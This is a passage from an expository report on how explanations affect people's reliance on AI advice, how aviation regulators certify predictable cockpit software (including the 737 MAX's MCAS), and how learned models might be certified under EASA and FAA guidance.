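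Participants weren't careless about the task itself. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI, and decisions made in under two seconds were at least as accurate as slow ones, perhaps because the quick cases were easier. But everyone who encountered the hidden instruction had already chosen the same answer as the AI, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that disagreed. Users are therefore least likely to read an explanation carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

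*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. People solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking easier. Finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but following a route that someone else has drawn takes seconds, and a line through a wall is obviously wrong.

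Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions when they let people verify the answer. This accounts for many of the disappointing results. Highlighted words show which parts of a review influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. Similarly, a Shapley value for income does not indicate whether the borrower will repay. Such explanations could be perfectly faithful to the model and still not help users judge whether its answer is right.

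*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but accepted more of an AI's wrong answers. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. Some participants believed the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy, while others believed it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

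Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The study was small, the money at stake was trivial compared with a real patient's life, and the AI gave no explanations. Still, the result is a warning against assuming that professionals will catch errors just because they care about the outcome, since they also need some way of checking.

### Making people think first

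Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to interrupt people's habit of accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared three such interruptions with ordinary explanations, in a task where people swapped ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with advice from a simulated AI. One interruption made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less.

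The apartment experiments fit this result. When people priced every apartment before they were shown the model, those who saw its formula were no longer worse than others at correcting its mistake. The researchers think that making a first estimate led people to look properly at each apartment.

Some people may benefit more than others, depending on their "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that high scorers in Buçinca and colleagues' study generally did better at the task, while low scorers found it more demanding. In Cau and Spano's own experiment, in which 288 people judged loan requests, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. That experiment used explanations without forcing, and its task was harder than the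 one in Buçinca and colleagues' study.

Thinking first can also make people stubborn. In Johnson's study, people with little at stake who deliberated for longer kept more of their right answers, but also more of their wrong ones. If the AI is usually right, a design that makes users more independent can cause more errors than it prevents. People also dislike being slowed down, so a company that judges its interface by customer satisfaction is likely to remove the feature that prevents the most errors.

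### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 74 studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether people saw explanations or the AI's confidence did not account for the differences between studies.

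This comparison is demanding, because an AI can help people a great deal and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone, as with the fake hotel reviews. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether to have a person approve each output for the sake of accuracy. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, human review will lower accuracy in more cases, unless people get better at choosing when to intervene.

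Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants usually had not been able to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only ten studies included a group that was given the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations, the results depended strongly on this feedback.

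| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback after each case | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how much to trust the AI. Someone who sees twenty explanations, each with its outcome, may notice what the bad ones have in common.

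The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 results come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for those results includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The comparison also doesn't isolate what explanations contribute. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw explanations and were told after every case whether they had been right outperformed the AI, but so did people who got the feedback without explanations.

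Even if feedback works, many users can't get it. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A trainee, however, could get feedback by practising on old X-rays with known diagnoses, which would be a sensible use of this result.

### Advice from language models and agents

A language model usually gives its answer and explanation in the same fluent text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how this affected 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

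Both of these give the reader something to check. A contradiction is especially easy to notice because it requires no outside knowledge. But no developer will add contradictions on purpose, and if a model writes more consistently, readers may lose a useful warning without the model becoming more accurate.

Experts working with language models do better than the crowd workers who took part in most of these experiments, though they make some of the same mistakes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. For some questions, each team agreed on a first answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two agents, and then gave its final answer. The teams were more accurate than either people or agents alone, and they replaced a right answer with an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases.

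The teams' larger problem was rejecting good advice, especially when an agent agreed with them. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct one 64.5% of the time. When people and agents disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. A player can compare a cited clue with the question in seconds. However, players also trusted explanations because they contained quotations or resembled the question, neither of which indicated that the agent was right. An agent can quote the question accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

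The tournaments also included a decision closer to the one people face when they delegate a job to an agent. On other questions, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and the team's only control was to mute it. Given the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of these decisions came later than ideal, when the agent may already have lost the team points.

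An agent's explanation can also come at the wrong time. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, point out that an explanation given before a long job may overwhelm the user, one given during the job interrupts them, and one given afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. They offer no experiment, but Spillner and colleagues' results support their main claim that people ignore explanations they don't expect to need. If an agent justifies every step, its user may learn to approve the steps without reading the justifications.

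### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most when they answered a question the user had to settle anyway. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, explanations that listed the influence of each fact did not improve accuracy compared with other kinds of help from the AI. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy and, when the AI was right, reduced mental effort, but people found them less understandable. The benefit came mainly from people accepting correct advice, and counterfactuals may do much less to help people notice the AI's mistakes.

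No single type of explanation has proved best across tasks. A meta-analysis cited in *Perceived System Predictability* found no significant difference in performance between types of explanation. How well an explanation fits the task and the user's existing beliefs may matter more than which method produced it.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues tried fitting explanations directly to people's beliefs. Their system predicted the answer a person was likely to give and explained why the AI's choice was different. An ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the AI's choice, so people have to work out for themselves where their own reasoning went wrong. People who saw contrastive explanations became better at making decisions without the AI than those who saw ordinary ones, and they were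 no less accurate while using it.

This method depends on knowing what people tend to get wrong. Designers of an autopilot can learn this from incident reports and simulator sessions. A pilot who holds the mistaken belief Rushby modelled needs to be told when altitude capture disarms, and a general account of the vertical modes might never correct that belief. A new AI agent has no such record, so its designers would have to watch people misunderstand it before they could write helpful explanations.

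## What certification asks of software that people must operate

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a system meets the safety requirements for its intended use. For an airliner, it is an outsider's last chance to make the manufacturer change a confusing autopilot before passengers depend on it. A regulator can ask whether the software does what its specification says, and whether its operators can predict what it will do and correct it when something goes wrong. Aviation regulators have checked software against its specification for decades, but the US had no general rule requiring cockpit systems to be predictable until 2013.

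### Checking software against its specification

The usual method is to follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, accepts it as a way to get software approved. The developer starts with the requirements that the aircraft's designers set for the software, breaks them down into more detailed ones, and writes code to meet those. The developer must trace every requirement to code and to a test, and must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

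The amount of certification work depends on how much harm a failure could do. Software that could cause a crash is level A and has to meet 71 objectives, while level E software, which cannot affect safety, has none. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the autopilot must abandon a level-off if one is in progress and the pilot either turns the vertical speed wheel or changes the selected altitude. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

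| Test | Level-off in progress | Wheel turned | Altitude changed | Level-off abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a level-off is in progress, tests 1 and 3 differ only in the wheel, and tests 3 and 4 differ only in the altitude. The software passes if it gives the results in the last column.

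Test 1 is close to what happened to the captain in NASA's simulator, who adjusted the rate of climb and went through 5,000 feet. The software can pass because the requirement specifies that behaviour. DO-178C starts from the requirements it receives. Engineers check those requirements elsewhere in the development of the aircraft, but the software tests would not reveal that a pilot expects the opposite. Vakil and Hansman write that under the earlier version, DO-178B, the regulator does not review the code directly, but verifies that the developer has followed the process and relies on that process to produce correct software.

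Tests also cover only the cases that someone tries. A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, but proofs have been too slow and expensive for most software, though that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment.

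The claim that a pilot can predict a program has no precise meaning until someone writes down what the pilot knows, whereas the claim that the program does not crash means the same thing whoever uses it. Rushby wrote down one such belief, about altitude capture, and Heymann and Degani's test needs a complete user model. If manufacturers wrote such models, cheaper proofs might let them afford to check a whole autopilot against its manual. Without such models, cheaper proofs could make autopilots harder for pilots to use, because manufacturers could afford to certify more complicated software.

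### How US rules came to cover predictability

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its crew and autopilot made opposing control inputs, killing 264 people. The FAA responded by setting up a team that included European regulators, NASA and academic advisers, and published the team's findings as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

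The team heard concerns about pilots losing track of the automation's modes on every type of aircraft it studied. Even pilots with thousands of hours on a type asked why the automation had done something, so the team concluded that training could not be the only answer. It also found that regulators had criteria for judging how much work a cockpit gave its crew, but few for judging whether a design led them into errors, so officials relied on personal judgement and their decisions varied. Applicants often argued that the FAA should approve a feature because it had approved the same one before. The team accepted that this was sometimes reasonable, but warned that it could keep regulators from acting on what they had since learned about a feature's dangers.

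The team recommended that the FAA evaluate every new flight deck for errors that its design might cause. A general rule followed 17 years later, in May 2013, as section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the aims were to reduce errors caused by design and to help crews detect and manage those they still made. The key requirement is that "operationally-relevant behavior of the installed equipment must be: (1) Predictable and unambiguous", according to *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The equipment must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.

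An advisory circular, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), explains how manufacturers can comply. Pilots should have enough information about what a system will do, after their own actions or a change in the situation, to operate it safely. They do not need to know all of its internal logic, which is also the principle behind Heymann and Degani's user models. The circular also recommends that:

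- the design should be simple;
- the current mode should stay on display at all times;
- the display should make the crew aware of mode changes that they did not command;
- the actions that arm or disengage a mode should not depend on which mode the system is in;
- displays should show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next.

Many existing autopilots would struggle to meet these recommendations, including those on the Boeings whose mode buttons stop working in approach mode. But the recommendations are not binding, and the circular sets no minimum standard, such as how many pilots must predict a mode change correctly, or how often. Developers of level A software, by contrast, know which combinations of conditions to test. The FAA acknowledges that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crews are to make an error.

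The rule can miss problems for two other reasons. The manufacturer may assume that pilots have been trained on the equipment, so it can answer an objection to odd behaviour by promising to cover that behaviour in training. And the circular does not require systems to be predictable if they run with little or no human involvement, as engine controllers do.

Accidents in which crews had lost track of their aircraft's speed or attitude later prompted a NASA study of what an evaluator should check. *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019) lists 40 items, from whether pilots can reach the controls to whether they share an understanding of the situation. The researchers looked for a certification rule behind each item. Section 25.1302 was the most useful, with 29 entries in their table, while the next most useful rule had seven. But they found no relevant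 rule, including 25.1302, for some issues, such as whether the interface helps pilots stay aware of the system's state and whether it helps them recognise what kind of situation they are in.

This matters because an official often needs a rule to point to before asking for a change. Mumaw and colleagues had the impression that evaluators had been stretching an older rule against "unreasonable concentration or fatigue" to cover more specific complaints. They also reported that nobody had established a consistent way to apply the new material. They note that their list of rules may have been incomplete, and they counted rules, not confusing designs that had been certified. Still, it is a poor sign that specialists working on FAA certification could find no agreed method six years after the rule appeared.

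### Why design faults turn into procedures

Pilots can try out a mode in a simulator early in a project, but in 1996 the FAA team found that regulators often did most of their flight deck evaluation during flight tests near the end. By then, changing the autopilot may mean revising requirements, rewriting code and repeating tests, while adding a procedure costs far less. The team saw procedures being used in place of design changes and wanted this to happen less, partly because a procedure can hide the fault it makes up for. If an airline later drops the procedure without knowing why it exists, the hazard returns.

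An Air Inter Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 had a fault of this kind. Its control panel showed the angle of descent and the rate of descent in similar ways, and the crew may have set one while meaning to set the other. The similarity had come up during certification, but the people responsible believed that other displays would make up for it and that crews would follow procedures for monitoring the descent. The FAA team concluded that they appeared to have been wrong. According to Vakil and Hansman, a modification to the A320 after the fatal crash made the difference between the two settings more obvious.

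Guidance for airlines also places much of the burden on crews. The FAA issued AC 120-71B, a circular on procedures and monitoring, in 2017. According to JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, the circular's central advice is that pilots should keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is on. They should watch the instruments as they would when flying by hand, anticipate each climb, turn and level-off, and check the displayed mode after every change they make on the autopilot's control panel.

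This is sensible advice for crews who have to fly the aircraft as it is. A pilot who expects a level-off and sees a climb will notice the problem sooner than one who expects nothing. But the pilot needs an accurate mental model to know what to expect. The Melbourne captain noticed the autopilot's change of behaviour but mistook it for a fault.

Manufacturers have reasons besides cost to prefer a procedure to a redesign. Pilots carry habits from one version of an aircraft to the next, so a control that works differently on the new version can cause errors that the old one did not. A new design can also be worse, like the touch screen that left pilots less aware of the situation, or can replace one surprise with another, as Rushby's repairs did. The FAA team noted that highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the generation before them, and urged care with any change to a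 system that was already very safe. One major manufacturer told the team that other companies could make a safe flight deck less safe by modifying it without knowing the assumptions behind it, and wanted to take part in reviewing such changes. The team shared the concern but did not think the manufacturer should have a vote.

Caution can also block improvements. One airline wanted to add satellite navigation to its aircraft. All sides agreed that this would bring benefits, including greater safety, but the airline gave up because it considered the FAA's conditions unjustified and too costly. The case for leaving a flight deck alone is strongest when thousands of pilots already fly the aircraft with a known and manageable fault. It is much weaker for a new function that no pilot has learned and the manufacturer can still change cheaply.

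### What Boeing told pilots about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct the handling and keep the aircraft familiar to pilots. The company also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. When a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

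Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and the FAA agreed. Most pilots learned of MCAS only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people.

When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within seconds, using actions they already knew. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings, while MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had brought it back up. In September 2019, the NTSB found that the crews' responses had not matched Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that when manufacturers judge how pilots will respond to a failure, they account for all the alerts it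 would set off.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to recognise and stop unwanted stabiliser movement. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed just over four months later, in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but then could not move the stabiliser back by hand at the speed the aircraft had reached. Leaving MCAS out of the manual was a presentation fault, but no manual could have made MCAS safe, because it let one faulty sensor repeatedly move the aircraft's nose.

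Before the MAX could fly again, Boeing had to change the aircraft and pilots had to learn more about it. Boeing altered MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and lets pilots overcome it with the control column. The FAA required simulator training when it lifted the grounding in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew. The act also called for an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and regulators make about pilots' responses.

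Section 25.1302 might not have prevented any of this. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012, before the rule existed. Even under the rule, a manufacturer could have argued that MCAS didn't have to be predictable. The circular exempts automatic systems that are designed to work without the pilots' involvement, although these can still surprise the crew when they fail.

### Certifying against the operator's model

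Vakil and Hansman had proposed in 2000 that certification should begin from what pilots need to understand. They originally set out to write a list of guidelines for designers, but found that designers already knew most of them, such as keeping the system consistent and simple. They decided that the order of work had to change. Manufacturers normally build the software first and then write training material to describe it, so every oddity in the software becomes something for pilots to learn. Their alternative, which they called the Operator Directed Process, reverses this:

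1. The designers work out which functions the system needs in its real operating environment.
2. With pilots' help, they write an operator's model, a description of the system that pilots can use. It must explain every behaviour that matters in operation, including in emergencies.
3. They derive the training material and procedures from this model and show them to pilots.
4. They derive the software specification from the training material, adding the technical detail that programmers need.
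5. They build and test prototypes. If a technical limit makes the software depart from the model, they must change the model and the training too, and judge whether pilots can still use them.
6. The regulator compares the finished system with the original model and training material as well as with its specification.
7. Anyone who modifies the system later checks the change against the same model.

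If no usable model can explain a function, the designers may have to simplify the function or drop it. The process would therefore expose many structural faults while they were still easy to fix. Designers would have to list exceptions in the operator's model and justify them, such as the 737's altitude hold button doing nothing while the autopilot tracks the glide slope. A written model would also help with the problem that worried the manufacturer in 1996, because a company modifying the flight deck could read the assumptions behind its design.

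Vakil and Hansman tried part of the process on a handheld device that doctors used to record charges for treating patients. Its operator's model was a stack of the paper billing cards that the doctors already carried, with a few improvements such as sorting. When the developers found small inconsistencies in the software while writing the documentation, they corrected the software instead of documenting them. The model did not cover every case. A doctor could select a box and then scroll it off the screen, and the developers had to ask whether the doctor should still be able to change it.

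Eleven doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital used the device for two weeks after a ten-minute training session. All of them considered the training adequate, and about 90% found the device easy to use and said they would probably or definitely want to keep using it. But activity logs showed that some used it daily and others rarely. The doctors received the device as payment for taking part, which may have led them to rate it more favorably.

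The trial had no control group, so it cannot show that the process made the device easier to use. A conventional team might have built something just as good, since the task was simple and the paper cards supplied a model that every doctor knew. The developers also skipped the most distinctive step of the process by working from sketches of the screens and leaving the formal training material until the end. Vakil and Hansman concluded that this step mattered less than they had expected, at least for a small system. No regulator compared the device with the model, and nobody asked the doctors to predict what the device would do.

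An autopilot would be a much harder test because it has no stack of cards to imitate. Two teams could build the same vertical navigation function, one in the usual order and the other starting from the operator's model. Pilots with the same hours of training could then try to predict what each version would do.

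## Certifying learned models that cannot be fully explained

An autopilot's specification states what the software should do in each mode, so a regulator can check the code, the manual and the pilots' expectations against it. Nobody can write such a specification for a model that finds runways in camera images. For the most dangerous functions, running the model long enough to count its failures would take hundreds of thousands of years, so testing of this kind cannot replace the specification.

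### How long a test would have to last

Aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That means e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so

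T = −ln(0.05) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

which is about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
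| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli used the same exponential model at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

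The calculation generously assumes that the failure rate stays constant, the test presents the same mix of situations as real service, and the tester recognises every failure. The system must also stay the same, because a new version has no record of its own. If the test plan allows one failure, the required testing grows from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

Butler and Finelli tested whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already fixed. They used data from an earlier experiment in which removing bugs from a program had made failures steadily rarer. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. There is even less reason to trust such a trend for a learned model, because retraining it to fix one error can create others.

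Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how well a system's past reliability predicts its future reliability. If a tester starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another T hours without failing is only about 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be claimed on scientific grounds as relatively modest.

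Testing is enough for modest claims. A diagnostic model that gets 299 randomly chosen cases right in a row has an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. A computer can also run many thousands of test decisions a day, even for a model that makes only one a day in use. But each test case needs a known answer, and for X-rays that means finding patients whose diagnosis later became certain.

Conventional software cannot pass a billion-hour test either. Regulators approve it because developers can trace each line of code to a requirement, as DO-178C demands. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this tracing fails for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes from the training process and the resulting numbers, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also describes such networks as non-deterministic, which is a little misleading, since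 a network normally gives the same output for the same input once training stops. Certification is difficult because nobody can derive that output from the requirements.

### What developers offer in place of a failure count

Without a specification or a long enough test, developers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has worked with the company Daedalean to study one example, a system that uses a camera to guide landings.

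The simplest safeguard is to limit the conditions in which the system may operate. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers guarantee its performance, such as daylight, paved runways and a certain range of approach angles. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024) calls for the system to check that its inputs stay within these limits, in both range and distribution. Checking the distribution matters because a combination of conditions can be new even when each one is within range. For example, a low sun and a wet runway may both appear often in the training images, but never together.

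The training data have to match these conditions. EASA calls its process for checking this "learning assurance". Developers have to show that their data are correct and representative, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists further requirements, including a record of where the data came from and separate training and test sets. These checks can find that the data contain too few examples of wet runways only if somebody has thought of wet runways as a category.

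For small networks, a formal proof can cover every input in a region. Katz and colleagues (2017) used a program called Reluplex to examine networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. If we know which units pass on their inputs, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one, so Reluplex splits the problem into cases only where it has to. It proved, for example, that networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. It also found an input for which one network broke a different rule.

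Faster computers and AI-written proofs will make it possible to verify larger networks, but they will help less with networks that take camera images as input. The collision network's inputs include distances and angles, so developers can define "another aircraft is straight ahead" as a range of input values, but nobody can define "the image contains a runway" as a range of pixel values. Developers can prove that slightly changing the brightness of a particular image will not change the network's answer, which is useful, but the proof does not cover images of other runways.

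Another approach is to pair the unproven learned model with a simple monitor, which engineers write as conventional software and verify in the usual way. The monitor might compare the runway's apparent position with satellite navigation and, if the two differ too much, hand control to a conventional autopilot that abandons the landing. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) recommends monitoring during operation and lists a predictable fallback among the requirements for putting learned models into service.

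A monitor is probably the strongest of these safeguards where one is possible, because its developers can prove what it does whatever the model outputs. But they can multiply the model's failure rate by the monitor's only if the two fail independently. In that case, a model that fails once in 100,000 hours and a monitor that misses one failure in 10,000 would together meet the billion-hour target. Even if the monitor has its own camera, the same fog might blind both, and Butler and Finelli found no adequate justification for assuming independence even between separately written programs.

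The monitor also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft can climb away from a runway, but a diagnostic model can only pass the X-ray to a doctor, who may be tired or less accurate than the model. When a monitor takes over from a model in flight, the aircraft changes mode without a command from the pilot, which is how many automation surprises begin. The display and the manual have to account for that change like any other, and Heymann and Degani's test can check whether they do, because the monitor and the fallback have ordinary modes.

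### Explanations for developers, operators and investigators

Explanations are another kind of evidence, and their value depends heavily on who uses them. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA distinguishes explanations for developers, for users during operations, and for those who govern and maintain the system afterwards. EASA's concept paper groups developers with investigators because both want a detailed account of the model's inner workings, while a pilot wants an explanation suited to the task at hand.

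Developers use explanations to look for faults before release. If a heat map highlights the word "portable" on an X-ray, they may suspect that the model relies on that word, and they can test this by erasing it and running the model again. If the map was wrong, they lose only a little time. The greater danger is that a misleading map looks sensible and they stop looking for faults. EASA asks developers to identify and document their explanation methods. Its examples for image models include local approximations and heat maps, which are kinds of method that have failed some tests of faithfulness. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

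Operators have only seconds to respond and usually cannot run an experiment. For a pilot at 500 feet, the message "Runway position doubtful" would be more useful than a heat map over the runway, and the system can produce it from its monitoring without explaining the network. EASA asks for an indication of confidence in the model's output and for checks that both the confidence and the output stay within set limits. The confidence figure still needs testing, because if the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, the display misinforms the pilot with a precise-looking number.

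EASA also hopes that explanations will build users' trust, though it recognises that an explanation warning of a malfunction should reduce it. Trust is a poor target for a certification test because, in experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an AI's answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

Investigators have months to study what happened. EASA asks developers to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. On an aircraft, the memory that stores this data has to survive a crash. The recording should also show when communication between the user and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user was doing.

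With those records and a copy of the exact model, investigators can replay the last approach, remove a shadow from the image and see whether the model then finds the runway. They can repeat such tests thousands of times. Bilodeau and colleagues needed 20,000 queries to answer one question about a model, which would be impractical in a cockpit but is easily feasible in an accident investigation. The tests observe the model's behaviour directly, so their results don't depend on any explanation method being faithful. But if the operator has installed an update and nobody kept the old version, investigators can no longer test the model that was used on the flight.

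### Aviation rules in December 2026

EASA's guidance classifies systems by how much authority they have. At level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision. At level 2, the system can decide and act by itself, while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may supervise from a distance or be absent.

The 2024 concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. It defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It names five attributes for explanations to users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Validity is the closest to faithfulness. The paper therefore asks for more than the availability of an explanation, but EASA admits that current technology may not be able to meet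 some of its objectives.

The concept paper is guidance, although EASA can apply parts of it to a particular project. Binding rules are being developed, and on 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and forbids safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Both restrictions follow from the hours of testing required, since a less critical function has a lower safety target that takes fewer hours to demonstrate, and a model that keeps changing never accumulates test hours on a single version.

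EASA writes in its own summary, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until then, manufacturers can see what EASA wants from AI in general but not exactly what it will require of a cockpit. In June, EASA also released for comment a draft third issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to level 3.

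The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every neural network that processes images. EASA's concept paper states a more limited aim, which is to open the black box "as much as practicable".

The industry is writing its own standard for how developers build and check such systems. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began the joint project in 2019. Their document, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but by that month the target was December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification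 Completeness*. EUROCAE also planned separate reports on human factors, for the end of 2026, and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for mid-2027.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in use. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk applications and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap is a plan and does not require explanations. Section 25.1302, the existing rule on predictable cockpit equipment, still applies to any behaviour of a learned model that a pilot encounters. EASA considers its own version of the rule an adequate starting point for level 1.

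### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

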